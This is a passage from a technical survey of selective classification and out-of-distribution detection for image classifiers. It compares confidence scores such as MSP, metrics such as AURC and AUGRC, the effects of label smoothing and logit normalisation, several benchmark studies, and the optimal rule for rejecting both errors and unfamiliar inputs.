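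The gaps on new classes look small partly because AURC has a high minimum in those tests. The house-number test mixes 26,032 unfamiliar images with about 8,500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, so even a perfect confidence score would have an AURC of about 409. MSP is 20 above that minimum and the maximum logit is 12 above it, so the maximum logit removes about two-fifths of MSP's avoidable AURC. But three in four inputs in this test are unfamiliar, and the gain would be much smaller for a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes.

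### A definition of OOD that depends on the classifier

Averly and Chao (*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, 2023) arrive at the failure label by redefining OOD. Under their "model-specific" definition, a detector should reject an input if the deployed classifier would mislabel it, and accept it otherwise.

They illustrate the need for this with two versions of ResNet-50 on the restyled images of ImageNet-R. The ordinary version labels 36% of these images correctly, and a version trained with CLIP labels 61% correctly. When MSP's threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, it accepts 72% of the ImageNet-R images with the first network and 92% with the second. A benchmark that required the detector to reject every shifted image would therefore penalise the network that labels more of them correctly.

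Accepting every shifted image would be no better. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them with high confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies none of these photographs correctly, but MSP accepts 82% of them at the same threshold.

Averly and Chao compared five post-hoc scores on ImageNet classifiers: MSP, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm. For each score, they set the threshold to accept 95% of the *correct* ID predictions, then counted the errors it also accepted. MSP accepted the smallest share of ID errors with every classifier. It was also generally the best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on four datasets with covariate shifts. On eight sets of new classes, no score was consistently best.

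The choice of threshold also explains part of MSP's weakness in ordinary OOD tests. Misclassified ID images tend to have low scores, so accepting 95% of all ID images requires a lower threshold than accepting 95% of the correctly classified ones. The higher threshold rejected more new-class images with all five scores. MSP improved most and reached about the same level as the more advanced scores.

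### Softmax values that round to one

Rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. If the top logit leads the others by about 17 or more, the computer stores the softmax value as exactly 1. Two predictions with leads of 20 and 30 then have the same score, although the second is more confident.

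Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they tried to save disk space by storing logits as 16-bit numbers. The table shows the effect on ID images for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, which is 98.8% accurate.

| Precision | Softmax values rounded to 1 | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.5 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

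Rounding can change which score ranks higher. On the same test, the maximum logit has an AURC of 1.3 and the Mahalanobis distance 1.5. Both beat MSP when it uses 32-bit softmax values but lose to it when it uses 64-bit values. Earlier comparisons that used vision transformers and 32-bit softmax values may therefore have underrated MSP. Rounding to 32 bits made little difference on the CNNs, which are less confident.

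The fault also limits deployed systems. If 82% of the predictions have a score of exactly 1, no threshold can select the most confident half. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax.

Tied scores cause a further problem for AURC because the result can depend on the order in which the program lists them. Suppose four predictions tie for the highest score and one of them is wrong. The selective risk over the first four steps averages 52% if the program lists the error first and 6% if it lists the error last. For each group of tied scores, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order, which in this example is 25% at every step. Jaeger and colleagues instead compute the risk only at thresholds that separate distinct scores. They found that in an earlier program the risk dropped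 to zero beyond the last such threshold, which favored scores with many ties at the top.

### One threshold, tested on corrupted images

AURC averages over thresholds, but an appendix to the FD-Shifts study tests how well a single threshold keeps selective risk within a target. The test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, scores from ConfidNet, and a target of at most 15%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure chose the threshold from validation images. It finds the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the chance of exceeding the target risk below a limit, δ. It needs only a ranking and a set of labelled examples.

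On ID test images, the risk stayed within the target or exceeded it by a negligible amount. On corrupted images, the guarantee began to fail, starting with the thresholds set with the least strict δ. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the validation images, and the corrupted images did not. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 73% on ID images to an average of 45% on corrupted ones. A stricter δ adds some margin, but it protects against an unlucky validation sample, not against a distribution shift of unknown size.

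### How a few confident errors dominate AURC

In 2024, Traub and colleagues, a team that includes three of the four creators of FD-Shifts, argued that AURC was the wrong metric for the benchmark because it weights confident errors heavily.

An error's rank determines its weight in AURC. Suppose a fraction G of the N inputs score lower than an error. The system then accepts that error at every coverage from 1 − G to 1. At coverage c it gives cN answers, so the error adds 1/(cN) to the selective risk. The error's average contribution over all coverages is −ln(1 − G)/N. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the same logarithmic weight in its formula for AURC.

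In AUGRC, the error adds 1/N at each coverage where the system accepts it, no matter how few answers the system gives, so it adds G/N on average across all coverages.

| Inputs that score lower than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

An error near the very top of the ranking counts ten times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

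Traub and colleagues compared DeepGamblers' score with the entropy of averaged dropout passes on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and the higher AUROC, but the worse AURC. Its classifier made 446 errors, and four of them caused the peaks in selective risk at coverages up to about 27%. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset, so AURC partly measured label quality.

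### AUGRC

AUGRC can be calculated from two familiar numbers, the classifier's accuracy (acc) and the AUROC for ranking correct predictions above errors (AUROC_f):

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

The formula gives the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has a higher score than the second. This can happen in two ways. The first prediction can be wrong and the second right, with probability (1 − acc) × acc, in which case the first has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC_f. Or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − acc)², in which case the first has the higher score half the time.

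A system with an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC_f of 0.90 has a first term of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0090 and a second term of 0.10² / 2 = 0.0050, so its AUGRC is 0.0140. A system with an accuracy of 0.94 but an AUROC_f of only 0.85 has terms of 0.0085 and 0.0018, so its AUGRC is 0.0103.

The second system has the better AUGRC, even though its score ranks errors less well and the first would win on AUROC. Averaged over all coverages, the second system accepts about 10 errors per 1,000 inputs, against 14 for the first. Improving either accuracy or AUROC_f while the other stays the same always improves AUGRC, but the CIFAR-10 example shows that it doesn't always improve AURC.

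The averages do not determine which system is better at a particular coverage. If the first system's ranking mistakes all involve its least confident predictions, it could still have fewer errors among its most confident half.

Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores. On ID data, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' score moved from eighth to third. They repeated the rankings on 500 random resamples of each test set to check that the changes were not due to the chance selection of test images.

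MSP's ranking changed less. On ID iWildCam images, its AUGRC (again multiplied by 1,000) is 48.0, against 60.3 for the maximum logit and 82.0 for ConfidNet, the same order as before. No score beats MSP in every test, although MSP averaged over dropout passes does better in most. On ID CIFAR-10 images, however, MSP ranks twelfth of 13 under both metrics.

Excess AURC is an older alternative. Jaeger and colleagues reject it because it is meant to remove accuracy from the comparison, so it would not penalize a method that makes the classifier less accurate. Traub and colleagues add that it does not fully remove the effect of accuracy and still gives confident errors too much weight. The first objection does not apply when every score uses the same fixed classifier, because excess AURC then subtracts the same amount from each AURC and leaves the ranking unchanged.

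### When confident errors deserve extra weight

Selective risk is the share of all inputs that are accepted errors, divided by coverage, so both measures rank systems in the same order at any one coverage. The rankings can differ only after averaging over coverages, because AURC gives more weight to low coverages. It weights accepted errors at 10% coverage ten times as heavily as at full coverage, while AUGRC weights them equally.

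That weighting suits a user who plans to automate only the easiest cases. If a clinic lets a classifier report on only the 5% of scans it is most confident about, a few errors at the top of the ranking matter a great deal, while the order of the remaining scans is irrelevant. A user who plans to answer 95% of inputs will accept both extremely and moderately confident errors, so has little reason to weight them differently. Once the coverage is known, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than either average. Traub and colleagues also recommend selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong.

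Confident errors also matter in malware detection. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) studies Android malware classifiers that are retrained every month. Analysts label between 50 and 400 apps a month for retraining, usually those with the least confident predictions. They are therefore unlikely to see a confident error and correct its label for the next training set, so the error can persist for months.

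Herzog and colleagues use excess AURC as their measure of ranking quality. With one distance-based OOD score, errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical of the training data, so the system trusted them most. The study also simulated abstention with a monthly quota. For most of the classifiers, withholding the low-scoring predictions *lowered* the F1 score of the rest. (F1 is high only when the classifier finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms.)

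Giving extra weight to confident errors makes sense only if the test labels are reliable. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, a designer should inspect the most confident errors before using them to choose the best score.

### Whether later scores beat MSP

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether newer ideas help detect the classifier's own errors. Neither ran the full FD-Shifts benchmark, but both used the failure label and included covariate shifts.

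One way to detect errors is to check whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, and computed a score from how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Over 201 evaluations, this score was worse than MSP at detecting errors on unaltered test data in every family of models. For one group of CNNs, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

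Kalita and Singh also explain why. They prove that a change to the image can flip the label only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the size of the resulting change in the logits. The gap is already in the original output, so the test adds information only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of right predictions with the same gap. With the gap held fixed, the size of this movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance.

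The method was useful when confidence was misleading. It added information about errors on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, but not under other kinds of shift. It also separated ordinary images from ones altered to fool the network, with an AUROC of 83% against 37% for MSP.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, had more success by adding a second signal to MSP instead of replacing it. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

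1. It computes the residual of a new image's features, as ViM does, but takes the main directions from correctly classified training images only.
2. It measures the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts both the distance and MSP into percentiles, using correct predictions on validation images as the reference.
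4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ID validation images. MSP gets between 70% and 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

The first step matters because distances along the main directions mostly reflect how well the classes are separated, which MSP already captures. The residual is more likely to add information that MSP lacks.

The table gives averages over 77 shifted test sets for three ImageNet networks, with MSP before the arrow and CANARY after it. Excess AURC and AUGRC are again multiplied by 1,000.

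| Network | AUROC, right against wrong | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% → 85.5% | 58.2 → 57.8 | 98.2 → 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% → 85.8% | 61.4 → 56.9 | 96.1 → 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% → 84.1% | 87.5 → 78.0 | 155.3 → 153.3 |

The largest improvement in AUGRC means only two fewer accepted errors per 1,000 inputs, averaged over all coverages. Excess AURC falls by a larger proportion, 11% for EfficientNet-B4, which would fit a gain concentrated among the most confident errors. The gains are largest where MSP ranks errors poorly on ordinary validation images. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training, the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08.

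The other existing scores did much worse. Of the 18 scores besides MSP, only one, a version of SIRC, had a lower average excess AURC than MSP on any of the three networks. ASH, which led the post-hoc scores on ImageNet-1K in the 2024 OpenOOD results, had an AUROC for catching errors of between 58% and 76%. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 42%, so it tended to give errors higher confidence than correct predictions.

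Across five networks, CANARY matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 comparisons and was only slightly worse in the other three. However, 375 of the comparisons use the same 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, so they cover a narrow range of shifts. Shin and Kim cite FD-Shifts as the source of their protocol but include no new classes. Their results show a small, consistent gain over MSP under covariate shift, but not how CANARY would perform on unfamiliar classes.

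Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can also miss errors when an image's features are typical of the wrong class. The image's residual will then be close to those of that class's training images, and if its MSP is high too, the system will accept the error.

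## Comparing classifiers: 523 ImageNet models and later studies

OpenOOD and FD-Shifts mainly compare scores. The designer of an abstaining system also has to choose a classifier, and two equally accurate classifiers can differ widely in how well MSP detects their mistakes. Several studies therefore keep the score fixed and vary the network or its training.

### One score on 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. They used MSP as the score and measured each classifier's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions and its coverage at a required accuracy.

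AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. It was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.03 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Within single families of networks, the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. It was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 networks.

These differences matter most when the required accuracy is high. One vision transformer could answer 80% of images at 95% accuracy and 47% at 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC of all the models, could not reach either target at any coverage because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. A smaller transformer was less accurate overall than this EfficientNet but stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so it would be the better choice for a system that answers only its easiest cases.

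Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in only one respect to isolate the effect of training. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network, the teacher, improved AUROC the most. It helped even when the teacher's own AUROC was poor. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection slightly lowered AUROC in most comparisons.

Monte Carlo dropout lowered AUROC by 0.7 to 2.3 points on all 11 networks tested with it. Dropout usually helped in FD-Shifts, but that comparison used the MSP of the averaged passes, while Galil and colleagues used the entropy.

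The best networks were all vision transformers, but only certain training recipes produced them. Galil and colleagues could not explain why. The good recipes did not differ consistently from the rest in the amount of training data, the optimiser or the image alterations. Only the good recipes used 4,096 images per training step, while the others used 2,048 or fewer, but the researchers doubt that this could account for such a large gap.

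### Unfamiliar classes graded for each classifier

The same team also tested 525 classifiers on new classes. A fixed OOD set can be unfair to particular networks. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 did worse on it than every other model. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, instead build a separate test for each combination of classifier and score:

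1. They take the classes of ImageNet-21K and remove the 1,000 known ones, along with broader or narrower versions of them and classes that are parts of the same object.
2. For each remaining class, they run 150 images through the classifier and average its confidence. The higher the average, the harder the class.
3. They sort the classes by difficulty and select 11 groups of 1,000 classes, spaced evenly from easiest to hardest.
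4. They measure how well the score separates ordinary ImageNet images from new images of each group, using 50 per class.

Most of the unfamiliar classes appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one classifier, so a class that is near-OOD for one network can be far-OOD for another. A few classes were hard for nearly all classifiers. For example, every model labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that they resemble.

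Detection was close to chance at the hardest level, which by design contains the classes that the network is most confident about. This level may also contain some contamination, because the filtering removed classes but, unlike NINCO's, did not check individual images for known objects. Any class whose photographs often include a known object would tend to end up at this level.

Across all the models, accuracy predicted OOD detection better than error ranking did. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average OOD detection, while error ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with OOD detection at the middle level. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, error ranking was the better predictor, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77 across the levels, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for accuracy. For someone choosing between strong classifiers, error ranking on familiar images is therefore a more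 useful guide than accuracy to how they will handle new classes.

Some choices still improved one ability at the expense of the other. Monte Carlo dropout, which had worsened error ranking, improved the detection of new classes, especially easy ones. When the score was the highest similarity between the image and the name of a known class, the best version of CLIP detected new classes better than 96% of the other models, but it ranked its errors worse than other models ranked theirs. Applying the softmax to the similarities improved CLIP's error ranking but made its OOD detection mediocre.

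### Repairing the score

The weak relation between accuracy and error ranking could mean that accurate networks lack the information needed to recognise their mistakes. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show that the information is often present in the logits and that MSP uses it badly. They tested many scores computed from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers. The most effective takes three steps:

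1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their *p*-norm, which is (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), where the z's are the centred logits.
3. Use the largest of the resulting values as the score.

The designer chooses *p* by trying several values on labelled images and keeping the one with the best AURC. Fewer than 500 images are enough for ImageNet. The predictions do not change.

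A made-up case with 1,000 classes illustrates the problem this solves. Input C has a logit of 8 for its top class and 0 for the other 999. Input D has logits of 12 and 10.5 for its top two classes and 0 for the rest.

| | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Softmax value of the second class | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| Normalised score, with *p* = 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

MSP ranks D higher, although D has a strong second candidate and C does not. C assigns a quarter of its probability to 999 other classes, each of which receives very little. If training has caused the network to spread probability this way regardless of the image, that quarter is of little use for predicting an error. A high power such as *p* = 5 makes small logits negligible, so the normalised score is low only when another class comes close to the top one.

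Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the MSP of C rises to nearly 1 and that of D to 0.95. This fits the 523-model study, in which temperature scaling, fitted to make the softmax values more accurate, also improved the AUROC of most models. The models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

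Cattelan and Silva measure ranking by a rescaled AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation lowered it from 0.44 to 0.17. With MSP, this network's error rate was at least 5% at every coverage. With normalisation, it answered 55% of images at a 2% error rate, close to the 62% that the best vision transformer answered with MSP.

Normalisation clearly improved 58 of the 84 models. But it made VGG16, an older design, slightly worse, from 0.18 to 0.20, and in such cases it is better to keep MSP.

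After the repair, the classifiers' AURC followed their accuracy almost exactly, which is partly to be expected because AURC depends heavily on accuracy. The models also became much more alike on the rescaled measure, which is better evidence, although the more accurate ones still ranked their errors somewhat better. Much of the variation in the 523-model study therefore seems to come from using MSP on networks unsuited to it. A designer with a few hundred labelled images can apply the repair to each candidate and then, in most cases, choose the most accurate one.

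The gains also held under covariate shift, with *p* still chosen on ordinary images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81% on clean photographs to 59% on moderately corrupted ones. By abstaining on enough corrupted images to get back to 81%, it could still answer 52% of them with MSP and 59% with the normalised score. These tests contained only known classes. Normalisation could well help less with new classes, because it discards the overall size of the logits, which detectors based on the energy score or maximum logit use to identify unfamiliar inputs.

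### Why label smoothing spoils the ranking

Cattelan and Silva suspected that training with softened labels had caused the problem. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing, the most common form of this training. Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of that probability and shares it equally among all the classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each other class. Many standard ImageNet training recipes include label smoothing because it often raises accuracy.

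Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only the smoothing strength α. They did the same with a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. The smoothed networks had slightly lower error rates near full coverage but higher ones as coverage fell, and stronger smoothing made this increase larger. At a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed network did so with high confidence.

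The cause lies in how the training loss changes the logits. Each training step pushes a logit up or down in proportion to the target minus the current softmax value. Consider images on which the network's prediction is right with probability q. Over many such images, the average target for the predicted class is q without smoothing and (1 − α)q + α/K with it, where K is the number of classes. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push on the top logit equal to the difference:

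α(q − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, smoothing lowers confidence by about 0.095 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being right and by 0.04 when it has a 40% chance. Because it lowers confidence more for predictions that are probably right than for those that are probably wrong, the two groups' confidence scores move closer together.

This problem arises because real networks fit some images much better than others. If a network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its top softmax value would be (1 − α)q + α/K, which ranks predictions in the same order as q.

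This account also explains why normalisation works. If two predictions from a smoothed network have similar MSPs, the one with the larger top logit was probably pushed down less and is more likely to be wrong. Dividing by the norm lowers its score. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation largely undid the harm from smoothing.

Many of the models that ranked their predictions poorly in the earlier studies had been trained with label smoothing, but smoothing cannot be the only cause. In the vision transformer training settings listed by Galil and colleagues, all three successful recipes used label smoothing of 0.1, and one unsuccessful recipe used none. Distillation also uses softened targets, yet it improved the ranking. This may be because a teacher's targets can be softer for harder images, whereas label smoothing softens every target by the same amount.

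### Networks trained to abstain

Some methods build abstention into training. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods from three groups on 44 image and tabular datasets. Earlier comparisons had used at most seven methods and ten datasets.

Learn-to-abstain methods, such as DeepGamblers, reward the network for using an extra "abstain" output on difficult training examples. A later method, self-adaptive training, gradually mixes the network's predictions into the given labels. When the predictions for an example keep differing from its given label, the loss puts more weight on the "abstain" output.

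Learn-to-select methods train for a particular coverage. The best known, SelectiveNet, has a second output that accepts or rejects each example. Its loss combines the average loss on the accepted examples with a penalty for accepting too few, because the network could otherwise get a low loss by accepting almost nothing.

Score-based methods such as MSP, ConfidNet and ensembles put a threshold on a classifier's score. To target 80% coverage, the designer sets the threshold so that 20% of held-out examples score below it.

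Pugnana and colleagues compared methods on their error rate among accepted examples, how close their actual coverage came to the target, whether they rejected some classes more than others, and how they behaved on OOD inputs. No method was clearly best overall, and the right choice depended on which of these mattered most to the user. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant.

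A non-significant difference weakens the case for the more elaborate methods, though it doesn't prove that they are no better than MSP. They require retraining the classifier, while a threshold on MSP works with any classifier already in use. Cattelan and Silva also cite evidence that some networks trained to abstain gave better results with MSP than with their special output. Such training may therefore help mainly by producing a better classifier.

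### Errors and unfamiliar classes in one test

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) tests whether a detector's score ranks a classifier's correct predictions above both its errors and unfamiliar images. In the larger of its tests, the network learns 200 ImageNet classes. The near-OOD images come from 200 related ImageNet classes, and the far-OOD images show food, various objects and places.

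The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the combined test and for errors alone. Lower AURC is better. The last three columns give AUROC for OOD detection in per cent.

| Method | All unknowns (AURC) | Errors only (AURC) | Near-OOD | Places | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 586 | 42 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 570 | 30 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 576 | 34 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
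| ODIN | 590 | 45 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 78.5 |
| ReAct | 618 | 67 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 68.2 |
| Energy, tuned on outliers | 625 | 74 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 63.5 |

The ensemble did best on the combined test here and on a smaller one based on CIFAR-100. ReAct was the best method at detecting images of places but much worse than MSP at detecting errors and images of food. Outlier exposure did well here but was just as uneven on the smaller test. There it raised AUROC on textures from 71% to 98%, but it slightly worsened near-OOD detection and raised the errors-only AURC from 75 to 94. Kim and colleagues conclude that every method works only on certain kinds of unknown.

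Much of the ensemble's lead comes from its accuracy, which was 84.3% against 81.1% for the single network. If the combined test pools all 44,792 images, a score that ranked the images perfectly would have an AURC of about 510 with the single network and 497 with the ensemble. Greater accuracy therefore explains roughly 12 of the 16 points by which the ensemble beat MSP, and better ranking explains the rest. The source of the gain may not matter to a designer, since a system with fewer errors to catch is safer either way, but a more accurate single network might offer the same benefit with a fifth of the computation.

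OOD images make up more than three-quarters of this test, so the overall ranking mostly reflects how methods handle unfamiliar inputs. The errors-only column would matter more for a system that mainly receives familiar images. The ensemble leads that column too, and the three methods in the lower half of the table do worse than MSP in both columns.

### The 2026 probly benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on both tasks in *probly*, a software package for estimating uncertainty. The ImageNet comparison uses a ResNet-50 and averages results over three training runs. They measured abstention by the accuracy on answered images, averaged over all rejection rates. The OOD columns give AUROC.

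| Method | Accuracy when abstaining | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (baseline) | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 93.4 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Credal ensembling | 93.1 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Bayesian network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| DDU | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 92.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
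| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Label smoothing | 90.5 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

A credal method represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a wide set means that the network has little information about the input. A Bayesian network here is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. DDU measures how densely the training features surround those of the input.

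Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network at abstention, and they are the six listed directly below it. The largest gain was small, with the ensemble lowering the average error rate among answers from 7.3% to 6.5%. The ensemble ranked only seventh on near-OOD images and sixth on far-OOD ones. Credal relative likelihood was the best method for near-OOD detection but only matched the single network at abstention. DDU was slightly better than the single network at abstention but almost ten points worse on near-OOD images.

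The label-smoothing result supports Xia and colleagues' account. Smoothing lowered accuracy when abstaining by more than two points but left OOD detection on ImageNet almost unchanged, so an OOD benchmark alone would not have shown the drop.

On CIFAR-10, the same methods did lead both tasks. Credal ensembling and the credal wrapper had the best near-OOD results and tied with the deep ensemble for first place at abstention, at 99.7%. But one kind of ensemble that needs less compute scored 99.4% at abstention, above the baseline's 99.3%, while its AUROC for OOD detection was about 50%, no better than chance.

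Part of this divergence comes from the choice of score. Hofman and colleagues used total uncertainty, which includes doubt about ambiguous images, to decide which predictions to reject. To detect OOD inputs they used epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to capture only what the network has not learned. A method that does well in every column of the table therefore does so with two different scores, and a system that used only one might not do as well at both rejection and OOD detection.

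## The optimal rule for rejecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed system receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one stream and must decide whether to classify each one or abstain. It should abstain on images from classes it has never seen and on familiar images it is likely to mislabel. Xia and Bouganis (2022) named this problem selective classification with OOD data (SCOD) in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the optimal rule, which depends on how likely each input is among the OOD inputs. Designers seldom know this likelihood before deployment, and practical methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

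### Deriving the rule

Chow's rule is based on penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining. Narasimhan and colleagues add a penalty for answering on OOD inputs. The penalty is c_in for rejecting an ID input, c_out for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out for a wrong answer on an ID input. Right answers and rejected OOD inputs have no penalty. The three penalties are scaled to sum to one because only their relative sizes matter.

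For an image x, let p be the probability of its most likely class, assuming that the image is ID. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of x, which measure how likely such an image is among ID inputs and among OOD inputs. The rule then takes three steps:

1. Rejecting x has an expected cost of c_in × p_in(x), since only ID images are costly to reject.
2. Accepting x has an expected cost of (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) × p_in(x) + c_out × p_out(x). The first term covers ID errors and the second covers OOD images that get through.
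3. The system should reject x when accepting it would cost more. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the rule:

reject if (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

If p_in(x) is zero, the system should always reject.

Two older rules are special cases. If c_out is zero, the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) drops out and the system rejects when 1 − p exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out sum to one, ID errors carry no penalty and the system rejects when the density ratio exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is pure OOD detection.

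The table applies the rule to three inputs with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, so ID errors have a weight of 0.6.

| Top probability | Density ratio | Error term | OOD term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Reject |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.156 | Reject |

The system rejects the most confident input and accepts a less confident one, which no single threshold on MSP can do. Narasimhan and colleagues describe their rule as MSP with a threshold that varies between inputs. With these costs, the threshold is about 0.83 plus half the density ratio, so the system rejects any input whose ratio exceeds one third, however high its MSP.

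The two densities describe ID and OOD inputs separately, so the costs have to reflect how common each kind is. Suppose an ID error costs £6, an accepted OOD input £3 and a rejected ID input £1. If half the stream is OOD, these amounts give the costs in the table. If only 5% is OOD, the costs become 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 for errors, 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for OOD inputs and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 for rejections. The third input's sum is then 0.13, which is below 0.95, so the system should accept it. The second input's sum is 1.16, so the system should still reject it.

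In practice, Narasimhan and colleagues have the user choose a penalty for accepting OOD inputs and a limit on the share of inputs the system may reject. They adjust one parameter until the system meets the limit. Converting these choices into c_in and c_out requires knowing the share of ID inputs in the stream. Their experiments assume this share is known, though they report that the results are not sensitive to it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also extends Chow's principle to unknown classes, with different losses for accepting and rejecting.

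### How an unseen class can reverse the ranking

MSP can fail badly even when the softmax values are exactly right for the known classes. Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs also receives photographs of foxes. The table gives the true class probabilities for two blurry photographs, together with the MSP of a classifier that has learned cats and dogs perfectly.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP |
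|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The classifier has no fox class, so its softmax values are the cat and dog probabilities divided by their sum. For the first photograph, the softmax value for "cat" is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. Any MSP threshold that accepts the second photograph also accepts the first, although "cat" is 54% likely to be right for the second and only 9% likely for the first.

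Narasimhan and colleagues say that rejecting inputs by MSP can be arbitrarily bad. For any MSP threshold, they construct a case in which MSP and the optimal rule disagree about every input. For example, suppose there are nine known classes, all equally likely for every input, so MSP is always 1/9. With a threshold of 1/9 or lower, the system accepts every input, which is wrong if each one almost certainly belongs to the unseen class. With a higher threshold, it rejects every input, which is wrong if each one almost certainly belongs to a known class.

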